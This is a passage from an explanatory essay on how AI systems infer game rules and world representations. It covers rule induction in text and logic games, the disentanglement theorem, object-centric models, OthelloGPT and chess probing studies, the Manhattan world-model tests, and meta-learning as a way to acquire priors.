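Handing the game to a new agent did not lower the score if that agent had the full record. Compressing the record into 300 characters lowered the score by 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by another 1.82. Liu had selected these worlds for their large losses, so the effect is smaller elsewhere. Across all 56 worlds, writing notes from the full record raised Sol's score from 3.77 to 4.16, while the agent with its whole history scored 4.41.

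For example, an agent that had tried the door's button with only zero presses and one press would write that the button does nothing. The fact that the door was closed after one press becomes useful only when somebody sees that a second press opens it, and by then the note may no longer include that result. In Liu's chains, a fact that one note stated correctly was still correct in the next almost 90% of the time, but a missing fact appeared in the next note only about 15% of the time.

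Asking the writer to revise the previous note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, made little difference. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters raised Sol's score on the ten worlds from 1.65 to 3.83, probably because longer notes had room for raw observations. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the model's working memory and writing each new summary from that record. Twin's permanent log of moves serves this purpose.

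### What happens as rules become more complex?

Models also struggle when the examples are sufficient to determine the rule, so missing data can't explain every failure. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested this with Hero's Journey, a text adventure in which a warrior must work out which weapon defeats each guardian. The player reads accounts of earlier fights, so the evidence is passive, but the designers made sure it was enough to identify the intended rule.

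In a *compositional* rule, a guardian's class sets the weapon's size and the guardian's role sets its colour. In a *conditional* rule, the class determines whether the role sets the size or the colour. The performance score is 1 if the player always succeeds on the first attempt, and 0 if it fails or has to try every option. Zheng and colleagues also asked players to explain the rule, and scored the explanations from 0 to 1.

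| Form of the rule | GPT-5.4 mini: performance | People: performance | GPT-5.4 mini: explanation | People: explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class sets size, role sets colour | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Class sets size, but one role overrides it | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Class and role each add to the size | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Class decides what the role controls | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.64 |

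GPT-5.4 mini never explained the conditional rule correctly but still had some success with it. Zheng and colleagues found that its performance on this rule rose and then fell as they added demonstrations, peaking when there were still too few to identify the rule. Its performance followed the success rate of a player who simply copied a weapon from one of the demonstrations, so the model was probably copying too. The comparison with people is rough because only seven took part and the models were limited to short replies, which left them little room to reason.

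The learner can experiment in ZendoWorld, an environment based on a game of logic and described in *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026). The player sees pictures of coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids, and has to find the hidden rule that some of the scenes follow. It can propose a new scene and predict whether the scene fits the rule. If the prediction is right, it may guess the rule, and a wrong guess brings a counterexample. The player therefore has both of the queries that L* uses, but L* doesn't need to make a correct prediction before it guesses.

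An agent built on GPT-5 mini, a model from 2025, found 67.5% of the rules that involved counting one kind of object, such as "exactly one blue upright piece". It found only about 30% of the rules that compared quantities, such as "more red pieces than blue pieces", or combined several conditions. On the six games that people also played, the agent won 40% of the time and people won 73.3%. Replacing GPT-5 mini with Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly changed the agent's overall result.

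An agent could predict well without finding the rule. A second agent, which kept a weighted set of possible rules, predicted 75.2% of its scenes correctly but won only 13.6% of its games. People predicted 53.9% correctly. That low figure may partly reflect good experiments, because a yes-or-no test gives the most information when both answers are equally likely.

After about ten examples, the scenes the agents proposed as experiments would hardly have narrowed down the possible rules, even when the agents received exact descriptions instead of pictures. Scenes that another program generated at random were more informative. An agent with the wrong set of theories can therefore learn less from experiments designed around those theories than from arbitrary ones. Some players, both human and artificial, also came close to the correct rule but then changed their guess too much after a counterexample.

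The most successful program in ZendoWorld won 95.5% of its games. Its designers had trained its vision on these scenes and given it the language in which they wrote nearly all the rules. It chose experiments that best separated the remaining candidate rules. It failed only on the one rule that this language couldn't express, which seven of the ten people who tried that game found.

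## Can a system form its own representation of a game?

The most successful ZendoWorld program described scenes in a vocabulary its designers had chosen. A system that starts from raw pictures has to find its own variables, and the pictures alone may not determine which ones are right. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved this for *disentangled* representations, in which each learned variable tracks one of the independent factors that produced the data. No method can reliably learn such a representation from unlabelled data without assumptions that suit the data.

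### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose that every picture shows a disc. Its size depends on a factor *z*₁ and its brightness on a factor *z*₂. The two factors are independent, and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is

*p*(*z*₁, *z*₂) = (1/2π) × *e*^(−(*z*₁² + *z*₂²)/2)

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the axes doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

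*u*₁ = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and *u*₂ = (*z*₂ − *z*₁)/√2

Each has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The new pair therefore has the same distribution as the old one.

One learner could describe the discs by *z*₁ and *z*₂, and another by *u*₁ and *u*₂. Both could reconstruct every picture perfectly, and they would agree on how likely each picture is. But raising *u*₁ by 1 makes the disc both larger and brighter, by 0.71 on each scale. A million more pictures wouldn't be evidence for one description over the other, and other angles of rotation give infinitely many more descriptions that fit equally well.

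The theorem covers any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. There are infinitely many ways to mix them so that every new variable depends on every old one while the joint distribution stays the same. For example, one can convert two uniform factors to normal distributions, rotate the pair, and convert the results back to uniform distributions.

The mixed variables contain the same information but affect the length of rules, as the choice of language did for the tiles. If a key makes the disc larger, the rule for that key needs only *z*₁ in the first description but both variables in the second.

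Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of pictures. How well a model separated the factors depended more on the random starting point and the settings than on the method. They found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors, and no evidence that better separation reduced the number of examples needed for later tasks.

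### What breaks the tie?

The theorem applies to a collection of separate pictures. Videos contain more information because successive frames are related. Suppose the disc's size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one frame to the next, and its brightness changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. Size and brightness remain unrelated to each other across frames, but *u*₁ in one frame has a correlation of (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4 with *u*₂ in the next. Among all rotations, only the true pair (up to order and sign) has no such correlation. If size and brightness changed at the same rate, this correlation would be zero for every rotation and could not identify the true pair.

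Actions can also help an agent tell the true variables from the rotated ones. If a key changes only the size, it changes one of the true variables but both of the rotated ones. An agent that expects each action to affect a single variable will choose the true pair. A learner that only watches can similarly assume that few factors change from one frame to the next, and look for variables that mostly stay the same.

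Known structure can also help. Suppose each pixel is a weighted sum of the factors, and the factors are uniform instead of normal. Two such factors plotted against each other fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a diamond, in which a value of *u*₁ close to its limit forces *u*₂ to be close to zero, so the rotated variables are no longer independent. *Independent component analysis* is based on this idea, but Locatello and colleagues point out that it generally fails when the factors combine nonlinearly.

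An agent playing a game sees successive frames and chooses its own actions, so the theorem is less of an obstacle for it than for a learner given only a collection of photographs. The assumptions may still lead it to an unhelpful representation. On the four-by-four tile grid, a click flips up to five tiles. An agent that expects each click to change one variable might track which tiles it has clicked an odd number of times instead of tracking the colour of each tile. This would make each click simple to describe but complicate the description of the goal, which is to turn all the tiles yellow.

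### Finding objects in pixels

Designers can also build in the assumption that a scene consists of separate objects. The most common method is *slot attention*, introduced in 2020. *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes it as a competition in which a fixed number of slots divide up the image. Each slot is a list of numbers that can describe one object.

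A network first computes a list of features for each location in the picture. The model scores how well these features match each slot, then divides the location among the slots:

share of slot *k* = *e*^(score of *k*) / Σⱼ *e*^(score of *j*)

With two slots and scores of 2 and 0, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12. The model updates each slot using the locations' features, weighted by these shares, and repeats the process a few times. Locations with similar features tend to end up in the same slot. A second network then reconstructs the picture from the slots, and training adjusts the whole system to reduce the reconstruction errors.

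Nobody has to label the objects, but the designers make several assumptions about them. They set the number of slots, give every slot the same format and make the slots compete for each part of the picture. AXIOM, by contrast, adds new objects as needed.

Later versions use other clues. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) describes SAVi, which learns to predict how each part of a video moves, and SAVi++, which learns to predict depth. DINOSAUR reconstructs the features computed by a pretrained image network instead of pixels, so part of its prior comes from that network's training data. The two 2026 papers combine object-centred models with the kind of tree search that MuZero uses.

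These clues suit objects that move. The tiles in the grid only change colour, so a model trained to predict motion would learn little from them. A model with seven slots also couldn't give each of the sixteen tiles its own slot.

### The board inside OthelloGPT

A network can also learn to keep track of a game without slots or pictures, as OthelloGPT did from lists of moves. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) gave it each move as one of 60 symbols, without indicating that C4 is next to C5 or that there is a board. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then flip to the player's colour.

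After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, OthelloGPT's top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy on games that began with only three of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was 0.02%.

The researchers then looked for the board in the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a game. They trained *probes*, small classifiers, to predict from these numbers whether each square is black, white or empty. Probes with two layers were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were wrong about more than 20%.

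*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, warns that a nonlinear probe may compute information itself rather than read it from the network. A successful probe therefore doesn't prove that the network has computed the state of the board. To test whether it had, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output showed a different colour for one square, then checked whether the network's predictions changed to fit the edited board. They counted each illegal move predicted and each legal move missed as an error. Measured against the edited board, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

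Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found why the linear probes had failed. OthelloGPT represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, not as black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75% for black, white and empty. This representation is convenient because the same rule for legal moves applies to both players. The researchers could also edit the network's representation of the board just by adding a fixed list of numbers to the activations, which reduced the average error from 2.72 to 0.10.

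Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models and concluded that all seven had learned the board's layout.

### How much of this could a simpler method explain?

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) mentions a continuing debate over whether such networks represent the world or only pick up surface statistics. One way to settle it for a given probe is to compare its accuracy with that of a baseline that ignores flips. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, built such a baseline from a record of who placed each disc, and it got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got only 74%, so its score gives no evidence that OthelloGPT computes the flips. The probe for "mine" and "yours" is much better evidence, because it closed 92% of the gap between a baseline of this kind and a perfect score.

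OthelloGPT doesn't always work out the complete board before choosing a move. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, it often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Most squares are full by then, so simple features of an empty square's surroundings may be enough to tell whether a move there is legal. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves, so it probably uses several methods at once. Cao and colleagues also found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game, reaching about 7% near the end.

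Chess is a harder case than Othello because it has six kinds of piece and more complicated rules. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) had proposed chess as a test before the Othello experiments, because a suitable notation lets researchers test a model's knowledge of the board with simple prompts. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network to predict the next character in records of 16 million human games. The network made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and linear probes identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for an untrained network.

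Karvonen then deleted from the activations a piece that the network was about to move. This raised the share of its moves that were legal on a board without that piece from about 41% to 92%. Without the deletion, the network usually tried to move the missing piece. The network had also learned to estimate how strong the players were, which helps to predict the moves of real people. In games that started from positions reached by 20 random moves, adding the numbers for "high skill" to its activations raised its win rate against a weak setting of Stockfish from 16.7% to 43.2%.

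Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used a tougher test in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 chess networks and had an opponent play legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Every network made at least one illegal move. One network, trained on ten million random games, made an illegal move in 17% of games when the opponent played the moves to which the network assigned the highest probability. When the opponent looked for the move most likely to cause an error, the figure rose to 97%.

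Another opponent chose moves to make the board decoded by a probe as wrong as possible. If the networks relied on that decoded board, this should have caused many illegal moves. But in the networks trained on random games, this opponent caused illegal moves less often than one that played at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their networks the decoded board has no causal role in choosing moves. However, their probes read only the last layer, and a network may have finished using the board by then. Karvonen's edits are more direct evidence about whether a network uses its board, at least for his own networks.

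### Good directions from an incoherent map

Even a network that almost always predicts a legal move may have a poor model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and always lists all seven columns as available would be right more than 99% of the time.

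They proposed two stricter tests based on the theory of finite automata. The *compression* test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, so the model should allow the same continuations after both. The *distinction* test uses two sequences that lead to different states, and the model should identify the continuations that are possible after one but not the other. L* told the states of the door apart in the same way. A model passes if it scores 1 on both tests.

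The researchers applied these tests to networks trained on directions for journeys through Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes, one from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and one from random walks. To test how the networks handled detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the chosen turn with a random legal one.

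| Training routes | Location decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction (share of differences found) | Valid journeys, no detours | Valid journeys, 10% chance of a detour at each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

In all three cases, nearly every predicted turn was legal. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

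The compression test is strict, because a pair of routes scores zero if the network finds any difference between them. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean that half the map is wrong. The random-walk network still completed 97% of its journeys with a 50% chance of a detour at each step, so its incoherent map did little practical harm until detours became more frequent than that.

On the same tests, the Othello network trained on random games did well and continued to play legally after forced changes to its moves. A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on championship games, failed to recognise most pairs of openings that led to the same board, and broke down as soon as its moves were changed. Random games include positions that good players avoid, but there were also 20 million of them, compared with about 140,000 championship games, so the comparison can't separate the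 effect of variety from that of quantity. Quantity alone is a less likely explanation in Manhattan, where the network trained on altered lengths had about ten times as many examples as the one trained on shortest routes and did no better.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's laws

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a trained network does when it has to learn something new. In their *inductive-bias probe*, they train a pretrained network further on a small dataset in which the answers depend only on the true state. They repeat this with many such datasets and compare the answers the network gives for new inputs. The network passes if it gives the same answer for any two inputs that share a state and often gives different answers for inputs that don't. If the state varies continuously, they compare the network with an *oracle*, a learner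 that receives the true state. The network then passes if its answers for any two inputs are as closely related as the oracle's.

A network trained on ten million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. But it failed the test by a wide margin, giving similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers then trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance between them. A program that searches for formulas found a different law in each of five samples of the network's predictions, including *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). The program recovered Newton's law every time from the oracle's predictions.

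The comparison with the oracle is not entirely fair. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The orbits therefore contained little information about the planet's mass, while the oracle received it directly. Acceleration would have been a better target because it doesn't depend on the planet's mass.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the network's missing inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated symbol, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network could use.

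In the network given 100 past positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is perfect) and the force less well (about 0.9). In the network given only two, they recovered the force better than the ellipse, with an *R*² of about 0.999 for the force. Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian, after the astronomer who described orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions.

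Decoding the force is weaker evidence for Newtonian mechanics than it seems. Over a short time step Δ*t*, the laws of motion give approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The acceleration is therefore a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe can recover it from any network that keeps its two input positions and predicts the third accurately. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive-bias probe, so their experiment doesn't show that the network would use force to learn a new task.

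### When does a system use what a probe can decode?

Vafa and colleagues also used the inductive-bias probe on Othello, labelling each board 0 or 1 at random. A transformer pretrained on Othello gave the same answer to two inputs with the same board 70% of the time, about as often as one with no pretraining. It was less likely than the model with no pretraining to give different answers to different boards, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.84. Pretraining taught it to predict legal moves but did not help it learn other facts about the board.

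This is compatible with the earlier experiments. Edits to OthelloGPT's activations show that it uses the board to choose legal moves, which is the task it was trained for. That task doesn't require a network to distinguish between two boards that allow the same moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained networks to draw the board, many of the drawings were wrong but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real board. The networks had kept "enough of" the board for their original task, much as MuZero's hidden state can leave out anything that doesn't help it plan.

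Networks that did better on the inductive-bias probe also tended to be better at learning new tasks, such as working out which player had more discs. This suggests that a practical way to test a system is to change the task and see whether it can reuse its description of the situation or has to learn a new one.

Chawla and colleagues found evidence that a network can reuse its internal representation of a board when the rules differ. They trained each network on a pair of Othello-like games. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two trapped discs, and in another it removes trapped discs from the board. The networks represented the board in largely the same way for both games. A probe trained on one game could edit the represented board in the other almost as effectively as a probe trained on that other game. In a third pair, the rules were identical but the symbols for the squares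 were scrambled. The two representations looked unrelated, but a single rotation made them match almost perfectly. However, the networks had seen 20 million examples of each game, so the experiment doesn't show that they could apply an existing representation to new rules after a few moves.

If the tile game requires only a yellow top row, a probe might find all sixteen colours in an agent's activations simply because they were in the picture. Editing a lower tile might still have no effect on the agent's clicks. The informative test is to change the goal to all sixteen tiles and count how many more games the agent needs. Anyone can read Astra's written notes without a probe, but the notes also need a test of this kind. A researcher could change an object's recorded position and see whether Astra's next move changes.

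## Where can priors come from if no programmer writes them?

The networks in the Othello experiments saw 20 million examples of each game, and nobody trained them to learn a new game quickly. Researchers can train for that ability directly with *meta-learning*, or learning to learn, which gives a network a starting point, or prior, that comes from data. An inner loop learns a single task, while an outer loop runs across many related tasks and, after each one, adjusts that starting point so that the network will learn the next task from fewer examples.

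### Two loops and a ball

A common method, model-agnostic meta-learning or MAML, looks for good initial weights θ. For each task *i*, the inner loop copies the network and takes one or more steps that reduce the copy's error on some training examples:

θ*ᵢ*′ = θ − α × (slope of the training error on task *i*)

Here α is the step size. The outer loop then adjusts θ to make this sum as small as possible:

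Σ*ᵢ* test error*ᵢ*(θ*ᵢ*′)

The test error is measured on the adjusted copy, so the initial weights may do badly at every task as long as a few steps from them lead to good answers.

An example with a single number shows how this relates to a Bayesian prior. Suppose every game in a family has a ball, and the learner has to estimate its speed. Across the games, the speeds average 10 cells a second, with a variance of 4. The learner gets one measurement *x* in each new game, and measurement noise also has a variance of 4. The only weight is the starting guess θ, and one inner step moves it towards the measurement:

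θ′ = θ + α(*x* − θ)

The average squared error across all the games is then

(1 − α)² × ((θ − 10)² + 4) + 4α²

A starting guess of 10 makes this smallest, and the best step size is then ½. If the ball's measured speed in a new game is 16, the learner estimates 13. A Bayesian whose prior over speeds is normal, with mean 10 and variance 4, also arrives at 13. Although nobody told the learner that balls usually travel at about 10 cells a second, its starting guess has become the mean of a prior. The step size determines how much weight that prior gets against a new measurement.

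The prior's influence fades if the inner loop keeps running. After five steps of the same size, the estimate is 15.8, almost equal to the noisy measurement, and the average squared error has risen from 2 to about 3.8.

Larger networks have no such exact formula, but the connection extends beyond toy cases. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a formal link between Bayesian inference and meta-learning for reinforcement learners, in which training on a broad mixture of tasks gives a network a prior over tasks.

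In 2000 the computer scientist Jonathan Baxter worked out how much related tasks can save. His learner chooses a whole hypothesis space that suits all its tasks, then a rule within that space for each one. If *n* tasks share a representation, the number of examples needed for each task is roughly proportional to

*a* + *b*/*n*

where *a* reflects the complexity of the part that differs between tasks and *b* that of the part they share. An earlier calculation gave 240 examples for a rule in a well-suited language and 2,100 for the same rule in a general-purpose one. Suppose, as an illustration, that the difference of 1,860 is the cost of learning the better language. A learner with one task pays all of it. With ten tasks the total falls to 426 examples for each, and with a hundred to 259.

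The saving depends on the tasks having something in common, and the learned space helps with new tasks only if they come from the same source. Designers also have to supply the family of spaces and the procedure for choosing among them. Meta-learning can therefore let designers make much more general assumptions, but it doesn't remove the need for them.

### Putting a Bayesian prior into a network

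The outer loop can also transfer a prior that people have already written in another form. *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2023) did this with formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow an exact rule. One language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. An existing Bayesian program could learn many of these languages from ten or fewer examples because it was biased toward languages with short descriptions in a chosen set of building blocks, such as "one or more copies of".

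McCoy and Griffiths used a similar model to generate thousands of random languages, most of them simple. They then ran MAML on an LSTM, a type of network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time. In each episode, they trained a copy of the network on some strings from one language and tested it on others, and the outer loop adjusted the original network's initial weights.

They tested the network on 56 new languages. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian program, and about a tenth as many as the same network with ordinary random weights. It learned each language in at most two and a half minutes, while the Bayesian program took between a minute and seven days.

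The network could also learn from 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children, far more than the Bayesian program could handle. With this much text, the prior barely changed the network's *perplexity*, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word. A perplexity of 20 is like choosing among 20 equally likely words. The network scored 19.67 with the prior and 19.75 without it. The difference was larger when a much smaller network had only a thirty-second of the text, with scores of 51.2 with the prior and 57.4 without it. The prior came from artificial languages with at most ten symbols, but it carried over to English, and in these tests it helped most when data were scarce.

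Two later papers question what the network had acquired. In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"*, Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026) first object to the word "prior". A Bayesian prior is a distribution over hypotheses that influences the learner throughout, whereas MAML supplies one starting point and then leaves the network to minimise its ordinary error. McCoy and Griffiths had stopped training on each language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues continued for 55 passes, the network overfitted in all 56 languages. It fitted its training strings more and more closely but got worse at predicting other strings, most clearly where the test contained many new ones. The ball example shows the same effect after five steps.

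Their other objection is that the test covered only the 25 most frequent strings of each language. In the language AB, AABB, AAABBB and so on, a learner has to count the As and produce as many Bs. After training on 1,000 strings, the longest with 16 As, the network scored perfectly on the original test. But it ended strings at the right point only when they had 38 As or fewer. The Bayesian program had found the rule, which works for any length.

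This criticism seems right about the strict Bayesian claim. But the initial weights are still a prior in the broader sense of any bias in place before the task begins, because the network learned common strings from fewer examples and could count to more than twice the length it had practised. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) found that meta-training builds reusable mechanisms, such as counters, into the initial weights. Training on a single language could help as much as training on 5,000 if that language required a useful mechanism. If they are right, the choice of practice tasks may matter more than the number.

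### Learning to combine words

Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks can't systematically combine familiar parts in new ways. A child who learns to skip can immediately follow "skip twice". In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to teach this ability, by practice alone, to a standard transformer with only 1.4 million weights.

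The transformer trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated miniature language. In the language used for the final test, "dax" meant a red circle and "lug" a blue one. The word "fep" tripled whatever came before it, so "dax fep" meant three red circles. The word "kiki" swapped the parts on either side of it, so "dax kiki lug" meant a blue circle, then a red one. The transformer and 25 people saw 14 examples and then had to carry out ten new instructions.

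People gave the correct answer 80.7% of the time and the transformer 82.4%. On answers longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the transformer 77.8%. The scores are close partly because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them. The best of their trained transformers made no mistakes when it gave its most probable answer each time.

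Lake and Baroni also used SCAN, a benchmark in which a network translates instructions into actions. An ordinary transformer that had seen "jump" only by itself failed on 99.27% of new instructions containing that word. With meta-learning, the error rate was 0.22%. But the method failed completely on instructions that required longer sequences of actions than those in training, and on new sentence structures in another benchmark. They conclude that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the practice episodes, even if the question is new. A network that has practised on many grids of flipping tiles might therefore learn a new grid in a few clicks, but get no benefit from that practice in a game about pouring liquids.

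### Learning the learning rule

In both of these experiments, people had designed the rule that adjusts the weights. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at DeepMind, 2025) applied the outer loop to the rule itself. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a researcher decides what the agent should predict, typically future reward, and how each result should change its predictions and its choice of actions. Here, a second neural network determines both. It receives the agent's actions, predictions and rewards over a stretch of play and produces targets, and the agent adjusts its weights to bring its outputs closer to them. A population of agents learns this way in many environments, and the outer loop changes the second network so that the agents earn more reward.

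Oh and colleagues report that Disco57, the rule discovered on 57 Atari games, scored 13.86 on those games, higher than any rule designed by hand. The score is the average of the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is a human tester's score. Disco57 also worked in ProcGen, Crafter and NetHack, which is better evidence of generality because these three environments were not used to discover it. Disco103, which was discovered on a larger and more varied set of environments, was stronger still.

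The researchers assigned no meaning to some of the agents' predictions. Inspection showed that these predictions anticipated large rewards and how uncertain the agent would soon be about its next action.

For an individual agent, the learning rule belongs to *a*, the innate algorithms in Marcus's formula, because it is in place before the agent starts. For the whole system, though, much of *a* is now a product of *e*, experience. The researchers still chose the general scheme of adjusting weights towards targets, the design of both networks, the outer loop and the environments. The rule contains no knowledge of any particular game, so each new agent has to learn from scratch what a ladder or a ghost does. It is a prior about how to learn, which may be why it transfers between such different games.

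### Evolution as an outer loop

Animals have the same two loops. An individual learns during its life, and natural selection determines what the next generation starts with. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that most animal behavior depends more on natural selection than on learning, and that genome size limits how evolution can pass on its results.

The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. It has about 3 billion base pairs, each encoding two bits, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons. If each makes 1,000 connections, there are 10¹⁴ connections, and identifying the neuron at the far end of each takes 37 bits. A complete wiring list would therefore need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. By contrast, the wiring list of the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and some 7,000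 connections, would fit into its genome thousands of times over.

The human genome must therefore contain compact rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which. Zador suggested that this compression is useful because rules that fit into so little space are likely to capture something general. Favouring short descriptions helps neural networks generalise in a similar way. The rules are evidently enough to produce a newborn brain's basic structure. Marcus cites experiments in which this structure formed even though the brain's cells could not signal to each other across synapses, the main route by which experience reaches the brain.

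MAML has no such bottleneck, since it passes on an initial value for every weight. In principle, it could store whole solutions in those weights, which evolution cannot do for a human brain. To imitate evolution more closely, the outer loop would have to compress what it passes on.

Evolution, like the outer loop in meta-learning, can produce priors that are innate in the individual even though nobody designed the process, which works through trial and error over many lives. This doesn't make animals blank slates. An ibex that can stand on a cliff soon after birth didn't learn to do so, whatever happened to its ancestors. As Marcus argues, calling evolution learning, and so counting everything an animal knows as learned, makes the word too loose to be useful. He also warns that an AI system with little built in may have to repeat much of what evolution did over a billion years. An outer loop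 is a way to do some of that work once and reuse the result.

### Is pretraining a prior or experience?

The language models that solved the ARC-AGI-3 games had not played them before, but they had been trained on vast amounts of human text and code. This pretraining works like a prior for a model making its first move, because it was in place before the game and the weights stay fixed during play. Whatever the model learns while playing goes into its context, the text it is currently working with. This is *in-context learning*, and Lake and Baroni's transformer used it to learn a new language purely from the examples in its input. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* describes small networks that acquired this ability through meta-learning. They could then infer rules from a few examples and apply them to combinations of colours and animals missing from those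 examples.

Ordinary pretraining may have a similar effect without anyone arranging the episodes. A document often contains a small new problem, such as a program with unfamiliar function names or the rules of an invented game, and a model predicts the rest better if it infers the pattern from the beginning. Text may also pass on human priors. McCoy and Griffiths transferred a prior from a Bayesian program to a network by training the network on languages that the program generated. People expect objects to persist and agents to have goals, and their writing reflects this, so a model that learns to continue their sentences may acquire the same priors.

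Pretraining could just as reasonably be called experience. The model acquired its weights by learning from data, and the data contain far more than general habits of learning. They include descriptions of thousands of games, programs that search for routes, and discussions of puzzle design. A person who had read all that before playing would count as experienced. McCoy and Griffiths similarly call pretraining a form of learning that gives a head start on later tasks, and reserve "learning to learn" for training that aims directly at a prior. They accept that pretraining also changes a network's inductive bias, but in their experiments pretraining was a poor substitute for MAML.

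The two descriptions are compatible because they use different starting points. If we start from the first move of a game, everything the model or an adult human player brings to the game is a prior. If we start from the first day of training, the prior is only the network's design, its random initial weights and its training procedure, and the training text counts as experience. The equivalent starting point for a person is somewhere before birth. Pretraining isn't innate in either case, since the designers didn't write its content.

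Comparisons between people and machines are misleading if they change starting points partway through. Astra used fewer actions than people on most levels when both were counted from the first move. If we count from the start of learning, people are far more efficient, at least in how much language they need. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?* points out that language models usually train on orders of magnitude more language than children are exposed to. Both comparisons are accurate, but the first measures how well a system uses what it already has, while the second measures how much data it needed to reach that point.

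The label is less useful for predicting how a model will do in a new game than the distance between that game and the training data. Lake and Baroni's transformer failed when the new episode was of a kind it hadn't practised. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are unpublished, but they consist of grids, objects, barriers and switches, which human games have used for decades. One could test how much this matters by pretraining two models identically, except that one never sees text or code about puzzles and video games, and then giving both the same unfamiliar games. A large gap in performance would mean that the models rely on specific experience, while a small gap would mean that they had acquired something closer to a general capacity for rule induction.

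### Systems without general pretraining

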